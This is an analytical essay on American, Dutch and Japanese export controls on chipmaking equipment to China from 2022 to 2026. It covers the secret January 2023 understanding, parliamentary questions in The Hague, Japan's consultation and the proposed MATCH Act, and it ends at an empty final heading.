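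In October 2023 the department went further and made the companies' Chinese plants "validated end users", which allowed them to receive approved American equipment indefinitely without separate licences. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. By October 2026 both companies needed annual American licences to install American equipment in China, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), citing Reuters.

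| Period | What the South Korean plants in China needed |
|---|---|
| From October 2022 | One-year waivers |
| From October 2023 | No separate licences for approved equipment, with no end date |
| From the start of 2026 | Licences renewed each year |

An annual licence gives Washington more leverage than an open-ended permission, because the company must reapply each year and cannot be sure of approval when it plans an investment. Even so, Samsung and SK Hynix have increased spending on equipment for their Chinese flash memory plants, with upgrades planned through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington.

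In November 2026 Washington was holding back approval for American tools that SK Hynix needed at its plant in Dalian, in north-east China, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026). The delay endangered a plan by Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, to build two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York, because SK Hynix had hoped that earnings from a larger Dalian plant would help pay for them.

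*SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that Solidigm has since ended its lease-option agreement for the land. The newspaper has an interest in blaming American controls, but a spokesperson for New York's governor also complained that the administration had failed to remove obstacles to the investment. If the delay in approvals was the main cause, the United States lost a large factory project by using its power over an existing plant in China.

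American power over Samsung and SK Hynix did not lead the South Korean government to adopt equivalent controls either. By December 2024 the companies had depended on American permission for two years, yet CSIS wrote that month that Seoul still had no such controls. CSIS suggested that Seoul might prefer to leave its equipment makers under the American rule. If a South Korean company has to refuse a Chinese order because of American law, the government can tell Beijing that it had no part in the decision. The Netherlands and Japan had sought similar protection by calling their controls national.

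### What the allies could withhold

The American threat had an important weakness because the United States and its other partners need the same suppliers. Advanced chipmakers cannot replace ASML's EUV machines, so cutting the company off from American parts would soon damage chip production in the United States and Taiwan. A fine or a licence requirement for Chinese sales is a more believable threat because it would not disrupt ASML's other business.

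Washington also needed allied governments' help to make the controls work. The Bureau has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, and it relies heavily on companies to check their own customers. Dutch and Japanese officials are much better placed to inspect shipments from their own territory. Five days after the December rule took effect, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had to make sure China could not buy the equipment elsewhere, "so that's why we have to work with them" (CSIS).

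Japan may have used this leverage to protect a Chinese customer. The United States left CXMT, China's strongest maker of working memory, off the blacklist in December 2024, although CSIS considered it one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to making the advanced memory used in AI chips. CXMT was buying large amounts of equipment as it expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. According to an unconfirmed DigiTimes Asia report, the Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing it. CSIS thought Tokyo might have warned that it would keep licensing sales to CXMT even if Washington listed the company, leaving American toolmakers to bear most of the cost. But American companies also wanted CXMT's orders, so Washington had its own reasons to leave it off the list.

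### Coercion or consent

On the rival view, the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted the machines because they thought it was in their own interest. Their official statements are only weak evidence for this. Schreinemacher cited national security and Nishimura denied following the United States, but a government that had given in to pressure would have had good reason to say the same.

The Dutch cabinet's confidential licensing framework of December 2020 is better evidence of the cabinet's own views. It came almost two years before the American rules of October 2022, and because it was confidential, the cabinet cannot have written it to impress the public. However, it followed the American campaign against the EUV sale, which may have helped persuade the Dutch that the risk was real. It is hard to tell persuasion from pressure when the same officials deliver both an intelligence report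 and a request.

A senior American official told Leonard and colleagues in 2024 that Japan had built consensus for further controls across its government, and that Kishida's resignation would not change this. The official had an interest in making the policy look secure, but a government that was merely obeying Washington could have used the change of prime minister as an excuse for delay.

CSIS holds that Washington won the allies over in January 2023 by respecting their concerns. That view fits the law at the time, because the foreign direct product rule did not yet cover chipmaking machines. The first reports of an explicit threat to use the rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron came in 2024. But the allies had seen what happened to Huawei's suppliers, so they may have taken the rule into account without Washington mentioning it.

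In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that a government under economic pressure considers future disputes as well as the immediate harm. An adversary resists because any concession could strengthen its opponent in the next conflict and encourage further demands. An ally expects fewer such conflicts, so it concedes more under the same pressure. But a country also has less reason to coerce an ally, and will usually do so only if a failure to agree would hurt the ally much more than the country applying the pressure.

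Drezner's argument fits the controls on advanced lithography quite well. The Netherlands and Japan did not expect the United States to use its technological lead against them, and in early 2023 they could limit the harm by writing narrow rules. The argument also suggests why later demands were harder to meet, since allies that start to expect repeated disputes with Washington should resist more like adversaries. Each demand led the allies to expect more, and the Dutch cabinet came to see American control over Dutch exports as an infringement of sovereignty. According to Just Security, it raised this objection against the MATCH Act.

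Drezner later found that economic threats often succeed before anyone carries them out. This makes the record of 2024 difficult to interpret. Washington would not have needed to apply the rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron if the threat had worked, or if the allies had agreed all along.

The timing and content of a control help show whether an ally agreed with it or gave in to pressure. Agreement is more likely if the ally had drafted the control before the American request or went further than Washington asked. If officials had rejected a control on its merits and adopted it only after a threat, with no new intelligence in between, pressure is the more likely explanation. The evidence for agreement is strongest on advanced lithography, while the Dutch extension of September 2024 is ambiguous. It came seven weeks after reports of the American threat, but it also closed a gap that Chinese companies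 had been using to stockpile older machines.

After winning an exemption from the American rule, the Dutch government accepted the common European list in 2025 and so lost the power to lift the control on the best immersion machines by itself. A government that had acted only to avoid the American rule would have had little reason to give up that power, though it may have worried that Washington would end the exemption if it relaxed the control. The most direct evidence of Dutch and Japanese motives would be their risk assessments from before and after each American request, especially if these recorded what officials would have done without the request.

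## What parliaments, companies and European partners were not told

Dutch members of parliament had been asking about American pressure since September 2022. On 27 January 2023, while a Dutch delegation was in Washington for the three-way talks, Prime Minister Rutte gave parliament little reason to expect an answer, saying he doubted that any result would be "very visible", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM Rutte* (2023). When a reporter asked whether ASML would not need to know the outcome to apply it, he replied that the government's communications with the company "are also private".

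This secrecy made the understanding less legitimate. The understanding led to rules that ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron had to obey and that affected their suppliers in other countries, though none of these companies was a party to it. Legislators could question their own ministers but could not publicly debate terms that the ministers kept confidential.

### What ASML knew

Two days after the talks, ASML said it knew no details of the agreement or how it would affect the business, as Durbin and Madhani reported. The day before, ASML (2023) had announced only its "understanding" that the measures would focus on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to" advanced lithography tools. The company could have learned this from press reports, since Bloomberg had already named Tokyo Electron, which doesn't make lithography machines, among the firms affected.

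ASML may have known more than it said, since Rutte's remark implies that officials were talking to the company. ASML told reporters it expected no material effect on its 2023 forecasts, but it could have said that without inside knowledge. The governments still had to write their rules, and most of ASML's Chinese business was in equipment for older kinds of chips.

After the Dutch letter of 8 March, ASML still had no exact definition of the "most advanced" immersion machines and had to work out for itself which models the government meant, according to Bits&Chips' *Netherlands moves to impose additional export controls on ASML*. Schreinemacher had written in the letter that companies needed to know exactly where they stood and to have time to adapt. They got the thresholds on 30 June, five months after the talks and two months before the order took effect.

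### Questions in The Hague

Dutch MPs can put written questions to ministers, and parliament publishes the replies. The table shows some of what they asked three trade ministers about chip controls.

| Date of reply | What MPs asked | What the minister replied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2022 | Did Don Graves ask on 1 June for a ban on sales of DUV machines to China? | The conversation was confidential |
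| 20 December 2022 | Has the cabinet agreed to restrictions, and on what terms? | Talks with partners are confidential; no change of policy at present |
| 11 April 2023 | What guarantee is there that Japan will take part? | Japan decides its own policy |
| 11 April 2023 | Would the cabinet withdraw its measures if Japan adopted only ones that hardly affected Japanese firms? | No |
| 5 February 2024 | Why did ASML lose part of its licence? | The government judges each case separately and decides for itself |
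| 15 June 2026 | How is the cabinet working with other allies on the MATCH Act? | It is in contact with them, but the content is confidential |

MPs were told more in confidence. On 23 November 2022, Alexander Hammelburg of D66, a party in Rutte's coalition, asked for a "(confidential) letter" about the talks with the United States and Japan. Dubbeldam (2022) sent the request on his behalf in *E-mailprocedure brief VS exportbeleid*. The wording suggests he was willing to accept secrecy in return for information. The minister's public letter of 1 December came with a confidential annex that only members could read, according to the Tweede Kamer. Officials also gave MPs confidential briefings on 8 December and on 8 March, the day of the Dutch announcement.

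Parliament therefore knew something, but an MP who learns something in a confidential briefing cannot use it in a debate or explain it to voters. The December briefing does not seem to have satisfied Hammelburg. A week later, after the newspaper Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement, he and his colleague Sjoerd Sjoerdsma asked what the cabinet had agreed to, why it had not informed parliament, and whether it had consulted the companies. They may not have known the answers, or they may have wanted them on the public record.

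In their reply, Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022), the trade and foreign ministers, wrote that there was no change of policy at the time and promised to inform parliament of any. They did not answer the question about companies. Their statement that policy had not changed could be literally true even if the cabinet had already agreed in principle, because Dutch rules had not yet changed. The promise covered only changes of policy, so ministers could wait to tell parliament about a negotiation until the cabinet had made up its mind.

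Seven MPs attended the committee debate on 21 December, where the chip letter was one of five documents on an agenda that was mostly about arms exports. Koekkoek, of the pro-European party Volt, argued that American motives were partly economic. She asked why Washington wanted DUV machines back on the Wassenaar list when, as she understood it, the Americans had insisted on removing them in 2014, and when the minister would negotiate in a coalition with other European countries. Because MPs did not know the terms, they could raise the main objections but could not test them against what the government was offering.

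Boutkan, another Volt MP, feared that Japan would accept only controls that hurt its Dutch competitors. Schreinemacher (2023) replied in April by pointing to the draft list that Japan had just published, but she offered no guarantee and said that the Dutch measures did not depend on Japan's. Either the two allies had made no promises to each other, or she was unwilling to disclose them. MPs could compare the two control lists, but they could not tell whether the Netherlands had received anything in return for its controls.

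Zeedijk, an MP for Nieuw Sociaal Contract, asked the question about ASML's licence. Van Leeuwen (2024), by then the trade minister, defended the decision as an independent Dutch one. Bloomberg had reported that Washington requested it, but he did not confirm this to parliament.

By 2026 the Dutch trade minister was Sjoerdsma, who had complained in 2022 that parliament had not been informed. Like his predecessors, Sjoerdsma (2026) declined to discuss talks with allies, but he could say much more about what Washington wanted because the MATCH Act was a public bill. He set out its main provisions, explained that it could stop companies from servicing machines they had already sold, and said the cabinet opposed applying American law outside the United States. Parliament therefore had more to debate when the American threat was public than it had under the private agreement.

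### Japan's public consultation

Japan published its full draft controls and invited comments, which the Dutch government had not done when it announced its own. Companies could object to any of the 23 technical entries during the month-long consultation that opened in March 2023, but Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) told them much less about why it wanted the controls than about what they covered.

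Nishimura said Japan wanted to prevent military use of advanced chips, according to the summary in CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). He said the measure would complement the Wassenaar Arrangement and take account of the latest export control trends in the countries concerned. As a Japanese non-profit that helps companies comply with export controls, CISTEC was unusually well placed to judge this account.

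CISTEC supported Japan's plan to add 23 items of semiconductor manufacturing equipment to its export controls. Its response to the consultation, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), praised the ministry for using a clear list instead of the broad American controls on end use, and for allowing simpler bulk licences for 42 countries and regions. But CISTEC was "somewhat puzzled" by the official explanation. In June 2021 a government advisory panel had recommended export control frameworks among a few countries that hold a technology and share policy aims. CISTEC took the 23 items to be a first step in that direction, and asked the ministry to make clear that they were part of cooperation with like-minded countries.

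The consultation may have improved the technical details, but it did not lead the ministry to explain more fully why Japan was acting. METI's explanation of the final rules, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), repeats the March wording about Wassenaar and the trends in other countries almost exactly and mentions no agreement. The number of items also stayed at 23.

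The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade also complained that Japan had drafted the rules hastily, described the technical limits vaguely and ignored the views of companies, according to Huanqiu's *中国贸促会、中国机电商会、中国半导体行业协会发表声明* (2023). The council represents the customers the rules were meant to restrict, and Huanqiu is a Chinese state outlet. The claim that Japan ignored companies is also hard to reconcile with CISTEC's broadly favourable response.

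METI made the change by amending a ministerial ordinance, so it did not need a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Dutch government likewise used a ministerial order. It is unclear whether Diet members received confidential briefings like those in The Hague.

### The other EU states

When the Dutch announced their plans in March 2023, other EU countries said they would have preferred coordination at European level, according to Agence Europe. They had a direct interest because companies elsewhere in the EU supply parts for ASML's machines and lose business when ASML loses a sale. Chinese retaliation could also have affected trade well beyond the Netherlands.

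In September 2022 Dassen, also of Volt, asked whether the Netherlands would be in a stronger position if it negotiated as part of Europe. Schreinemacher (2022) replied for the government in November that export control was a national responsibility and that the Commission had no power to act, although the Netherlands sought a united European approach. American officials ran into the same division of powers. Citing Politico, van Gerven (2023) wrote in *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* that they had first hoped to win over the Dutch through the Trade and Technology Council.

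This explains why the other member states had no vote, but the Dutch could still consult them. Schreinemacher wrote in March that her government had been in intensive contact with the Commission and the member states to explain the control and win support for it, according to the Tweede Kamer. Other governments therefore probably knew that a control was coming. It is much less certain that they knew what the Dutch had promised Washington, or could still influence it. The formal notice required by EU law covered the Dutch measure but not the understanding behind it.

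### The American reporting law

The US Congress had just tried to deal with this kind of secrecy. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the government had to send Congress the text of binding agreements that it did not submit to the Senate as treaties, but it had no general duty to send non-binding ones, which were becoming more common. In *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022), a report printed in the Congressional Record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that officials had sometimes refused to hand over even the final text. Congress amended the act in December 2022 to require the secretary of state to report some non-binding agreements every month.

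The January 2023 understanding came too early for the amendments to cover it. They took effect in September 2023, 270 days after enactment, because the executive branch had asked for time to prepare. Even if the understanding became operative only when the allies' rules did, it was still too early. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July and the Dutch order on 1 September, less than three weeks before the American law. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the House of Representatives had passed the text seven weeks before the Washington talks.

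The law would probably cover a similar deal today. It applies to non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), officials should consider whether an instrument matters to relations with another country, contains a significant new policy, or is of interest to Congress or the public. All three factors would favor covering an understanding with two allies on chip equipment. The law exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but Sullivan and the Commerce Department led the chip negotiations.

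Officials might still avoid reporting such a deal by not writing it down. The law requires them to put binding oral agreements into writing but appears not to explicitly require this for non-binding ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Nobody outside the three governments knows whether the January 2023 understanding was written down. Even a written and reported deal could stay hidden from the public, because the State Department does not have to publish classified texts.

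The public record does not show whether officials told Congress about the understanding, or about any later promise behind the Dutch extension of September 2024. The State Department's published reports begin with October 2023. They are also an unreliable record of what exists. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the department to make its reporting more timely and complete. The publisher of the legal website Lawfare is suing over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a court allowed most of the case to proceed.

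The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also make a non-binding instrument reportable by writing to the secretary of state about it, even if officials consider it insignificant. A senator made such a request in April 2025 for the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the administration supplied diplomatic notes the next month. It is uncertain whether a request would work for a deal made before the law took effect.

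### The case that publishing the rules was enough

A defender of the governments could reply that the understanding did not bind any company. ASML and Nikon had to obey only the national rules, which both governments published before they took effect. Parliaments could debate those rules and remove ministers who had negotiated badly. An exporter that is refused a licence can challenge the legal basis of the refusal in court. Governments also need some confidentiality to negotiate, since an ally will say little if its position may appear in another country's parliamentary papers.

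This is a good defence of the control lists, but a weaker one of the unpublished policy officials use to decide applications, which can matter more to a company than the list. Security alone does not require such secrecy, as the United States had published its own presumption of denial. The Dutch more likely kept their policy unpublished because they wanted to appear country-neutral.

Courts are of limited help in revealing promises made to Washington. In an appeal, judges consider the reasons officials give for refusing a licence, which need not include such a promise. A supplier may also hesitate to sue the ministry that will decide its next application. The Nexperia case brought American pressure to light, but only because the dispute happened to reach a court.

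The deal as a whole is even harder to examine. A Dutch MP can read every entry in the order without learning what Japan promised, what Washington offered, or what would release the Netherlands from its commitments. Ministers may have put those terms in a confidential annex, as they did with other information in December 2022. If so, the MPs who read it could have judged the deal, but voters, ASML's suppliers and most of Europe had to rely on the cabinet's account.

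## How well the understandings lasted, from 2023 to the MATCH Act

Biden, Rutte and Kishida have all left office since their governments reached the January 2023 understanding, but the Dutch and Japanese controls are still in force, and the Dutch have extended theirs twice. That is a respectable record for an unpublished promise that created no duty in international law. The understanding was much less effective at keeping the three countries' rules aligned. The United States kept changing its controls, and the allies followed late or only in part. In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would set the allies a deadline.

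### The warning that Chinese buyers had

Bloomberg reported the deal on 27 January 2023. Japan's rules took effect 177 days later and the Dutch order 217 days later. Chinese chipmakers had already been on notice since 7 October 2022, when the American rules showed what Washington wanted to withhold. That gave them 289 days before the Japanese rules applied and 329 before the Dutch order did.

ASML and Nikon had to obey only national rules, which the Dutch and Japanese governments would have needed time to write even after a public agreement, so secrecy was not the main cause of the delay. But the allies gained little surprise from it, because the leak gave Chinese buyers a reason to hurry months before either government told its own companies which machines it would restrict.

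ASML's sales suggest that Chinese buyers hurried to purchase machines before the controls tightened. China accounted for around 15 percent of the company's sales in 2022 and nearly half in the second quarter of 2024, shortly before the Dutch extended their controls to older immersion machines. China's share fell back to roughly 16 percent in the first half of 2026. ASML expects about 20 percent for the whole year, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026).

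Stockpiling probably explains much of the rise, but not all of it. Most of ASML's Chinese business was in equipment for older types of chips, which the controls were never meant to stop, and China's share also rises when customers elsewhere buy less. The later fall in China's share may likewise reflect higher sales elsewhere. Quell reports that demand for AI chips lifted ASML's sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If China's share was close to 20 percent, Chinese customers spent about €2.3 billion in those three months. At that rate, they would spend €8 billion in less than a year, roughly what they paid for DUV machines between 2014 and early 2023, although the €2.3 billion covers more than DUV machines.

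Export licensing can block only machines that have not yet been delivered. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a Chinese plant needs ten machines a year and buys an extra fifteen before the rules apply. It would then have enough machines for the first eighteen months of the control, and those fifteen would keep making chips long after that. After delivery, a foreign government can affect the machines only by restricting parts, software and repairs.

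### Old machines, repairs and blacklisted plants

The overlay limit in the Dutch order of 2023 left out older immersion machines. The government raised the limit in September 2024 to cover more of them, about nineteen months after the Washington talks. In April 2025 it added some of the measuring and inspection equipment that chipmakers use to find faults on wafers. The American company KLA leads that market, so the second extension may have had as much to do with stopping other suppliers from taking sales barred to American firms as with ASML.

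Repairs are a larger gap. ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are not allowed to service restricted machines in advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even if they could no longer sell the same machine today. It puts servicing at up to a quarter of a company's income. The Dutch order covers specially designed parts and technology, so the Dutch government could already use it to restrict some repairs. ASML still services these machines, which suggests the government has chosen not to do so.

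The countries also differ over which buyers to restrict. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 did not include the American restrictions on named companies and advanced plants, so Tokyo Electron could sell an unlisted tool to a plant that its American competitors had to refuse.

| Matter | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a licence | Listed items, named companies and use in advanced plants | Mainly listed items | Mainly listed items |
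| Published policy on Chinese-owned advanced plants | Presumption of denial | Each application on its merits | Export possible where there is no risk of military use |
| Servicing restricted machines in those plants | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The understanding had no known procedure for closing such gaps, so closing each one took a new round of negotiation. After the requests and threats of 2024 and early 2025, Washington still had no allied limits on servicing when Congress took up the matter.

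Washington also updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 to December 2024, though ChinaTalk notes that it has made no substantive update since. The Dutch took about eleven months to respond to each of the first two rounds. If the United States issues a new rule every twelve months and an ally needs eleven to match it, their rules agree for one month a year. That would happen even if the ally accepted every American request in full, which the Dutch and Japanese did not.

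### Why the controls survived

Three Dutch prime ministers, three Japanese prime ministers and two American presidents have held office since January 2023. The Netherlands extended its controls twice, both times after Rutte had left office. No successor in The Hague or Tokyo used the change of government to drop the controls, although an unpublished promise would have been easy to disown.

The understandings lasted partly because each ally had turned its informal promise into ordinary law. That law stayed in force unless a new minister repealed it, which would have meant acting in public and explaining the decision to Washington. The Netherlands has not had the option of repeal for the best immersion machines since November 2025, when the European list took over.

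American pressure also helps explain why the understandings lasted, but it was not constant. ChinaTalk describes the second Trump administration as reluctant to update its controls and at times ready to loosen them, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. The Dutch still went ahead with extending their controls to measuring equipment, a step they had announced five days before Trump's inauguration and which took effect about ten weeks after it. This is some evidence that the allies had their own reasons for keeping the core of the deal, or at least saw no advantage in abandoning it. It doesn't show whether they would go further, since keeping an existing rule is much easier than adopting a new one that costs companies more sales.

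### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. Both bills gave the allies 150 days to match American controls.

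The House Foreign Affairs Committee then took up a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which allowed 240 days. The committee amended it further and approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act* (2026). In June, Baumgartner redrafted the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days.

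| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, as offered in April | House defence amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
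| Servicing in listed plants | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |

ChinaTalk's description of the House and Senate versions as identical in substance is nearly accurate for the bills as introduced, but not for the committee's substitute.

All four texts combine a control on machines with a control on plants. The machine control applies to sales anywhere in China of equipment that no Chinese company can make in large numbers at comparable quality. The original House bill automatically includes every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the distinction the Dutch drew in 2023 and revised in 2024. It treats three other groups of tools the same way, including those that make the vertical connections stacked memory chips need. The House substitute instead refers to entries on the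 American control list and disregards a technical parameter in one lithography entry. That parameter appears to be the overlay limit. If so, the substitute still covers all immersion machines.

The control on plants is broader, applying to almost any item with some link to American technology, including a foreign machine that contains a single chip made with American tools. It covers plants in China that make advanced chips, as well as those of Chinese toolmakers and of the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Japan had reportedly resisted the blacklisting of CXMT in 2024, so the bill would require it to give up a customer it had defended. Existing plants owned by non-Chinese companies are exempt, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix.

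Under the House substitute, American officials would begin talks with the allies on the day the bill became law. They would have 90 days to decide which machines and plants it covers and 120 days to report to Congress on the talks. By day 240 they would have to certify that every "allied supplier country" had matched the controls, or name those that had not. The term covers any allied country that makes such equipment or its components, so Germany and South Korea could face the same deadline as the three governments that met in January 2023.

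If officials could not certify everyone, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to machines exported from the countries on the list and prohibit their sale to the covered plants. It could do this by cancelling the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands had won in December 2024. It would also have to write to the heads of the companies concerned to explain their obligations and the penalties.

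In the House substitute, the American licence requirement for repairs applies to all servicing in the covered plants unless every ally has matched American controls, so one country's refusal could bring ASML's engineers under American rules even if the Netherlands had complied. American officials could then exempt the Netherlands but would not have to. The Senate bill avoids this by applying the test to each ally separately.

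An ally could later end the American controls by adopting its own. If the ally then weakened its controls, Washington would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The House substitute counts weak "licensing administration policies or practices" as grounds for this. American officials would therefore have to watch how their Dutch and Japanese counterparts decide individual applications, the part of the 2023 arrangement that the two allies have protected most carefully.

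ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as nearly permanent, because no president could lift them alone. But the House texts expire after five years.

### Whether the allies could meet the deadline

The deadlines would have been hard to meet in 2022 and 2023. Japan and the Netherlands would both have missed a 240-day deadline counted from the American rules of October 2022. With a 60-day extension, Japan would have finished with 11 days to spare, but the Dutch would have been 29 days late. Neither would have met the original bill's limit of 150 days plus 90.

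The comparison is slightly unfair to the bill, since both allies now have control lists they can amend. A Dutch minister could add older machines by changing a few numbers in an order. Restricting sales to particular plants would be harder, because it would require a kind of rule that neither ally adopted in 2023. The Dutch government would also have to give up its claim that its controls are country-neutral.

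An ally can satisfy the bill less visibly, with "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". If its published list already covered the machines, the Dutch government could leave the list unchanged and instruct officials to refuse certain applications. Baumgartner's June amendment would also let American officials send Congress their certifications in confidence and require the committees to keep them from the public, so the law could lead to another quiet understanding.

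### Servicing

Each text defines servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote help and advice on good maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants for this work, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines would stop working within a year without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that estimate. Most of the engineers are local employees or subcontractors, who could stay and work for the Chinese plants directly, probably for more money. Chinese suppliers could also provide some replacement parts. Immersion machines periodically need new lasers, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, but Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them. Advanced Chinese plants have also kept making advanced chips for years without service from American companies, though Dutch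 and Japanese engineers have helped with the other machines.

A ban would probably hurt most in lithography, because Chinese etching and deposition tools are close to what advanced production requires but Chinese lithography machines are not. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, though the plants would probably not stop as soon as ASML's staff left.

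The House committee's text replaces the original bill's policy of denial with a licence requirement. This could be a large concession, because a government that requires a licence can still approve the work. But the text also requires officials to certify that they and the allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase may mean that Americans and allies must treat applications alike, or it may refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding paragraph, which would make the concession small.

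The version tied to the defence bill in December may not contain the milder wording. On 7 December Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, still wrote that the act would bar ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China. The House had proposed the licence requirement by April, so a December compromise that included it would follow an earlier House text.

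### Where the bill stood on 8 December 2026

The MATCH Act had not become law by 8 December 2026. Its supporters had tied it to Congress's annual defence bill, but one senator expected it might be left out and delayed until 2027.

In July, Senate leaders put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of changes to their defence bill (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). Democrats then voted against opening debate on the bill because of the war with Iran and the cost (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), not because of chips. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Baumgartner's June draft shows that he wanted the MATCH Act in the House bill, but it does not show whether the House agreed to include it.

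Reports from early December differ on the MATCH Act's prospects. On 5 December, 葉 (2026) wrote in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, that Congress aimed to hold the final vote before its holiday break and would give allies 150 days. Darroch also expected a vote that month. On 6 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and needed changes. He thought Congress might postpone the bill if it could not agree on them in time.

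These accounts are compatible because Congress planned to vote on the defence bill in December, but whether the bill would include the MATCH Act was still undecided. The 150-day deadline is less certain. 葉's article links to the Senate's April bill, which has that deadline, so the figure may come from there and not from the text under negotiation. Gallego did not expect the underlying demand to disappear, because he saw enough support in Congress for further limits on China's access to chip technology.

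### The campaign against the bill

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, partly to persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner. By November the government had stopped relying on quiet persuasion and told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He planned to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December.

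His main argument was that "the Netherlands decides its own export control policy," as Darroch quoted him. Ministers said much the same in 2023, when it helped them adopt controls that Washington wanted, but now it commits them to resisting Washington. If the Netherlands tightened its rules a few months after such a law passed, few people would believe it had decided alone. Publicity makes it harder for the Dutch to give way, even on points they might have accepted in private.

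ASML could lose substantial sales, though estimates differ. Sjoerdsma warned that the company might be unable to do business in China at all. The Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. That would mean losing about half of ASML's Chinese business, if China would otherwise still provide about a fifth of its revenue that year.

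The European Commission took the Dutch side. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said allies should settle export controls through consultation rather than have one country impose them. Trade ministers from the member states also complained publicly, according to 葉. This was more European support than the Netherlands had sought in early 2023, when it negotiated alone and told its partners little. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would come under the same pressure as ASML.

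葉 reports that a senior European official told reporters the White House had answered the EU's questions by calling the bill an initiative of Congress alone. This gives the administration some deniability of its own. ChinaTalk suggests it could also be useful with Beijing, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the advantages of being able to "refer things to the Hill" in talks with China. It is less helpful with allies, because Dutch ministers can make a bargain with American officials and still face a law from a Congress that never agreed to the bargain.

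In a similar dispute in 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of talks and because the Netherlands and Japan have already tolerated American action against smugglers who move banned tools through other countries. The second reason is weaker, since a government can welcome help against smuggling and still object when a foreign law overrides its decision to license a sale.

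### A broken promise or a larger demand

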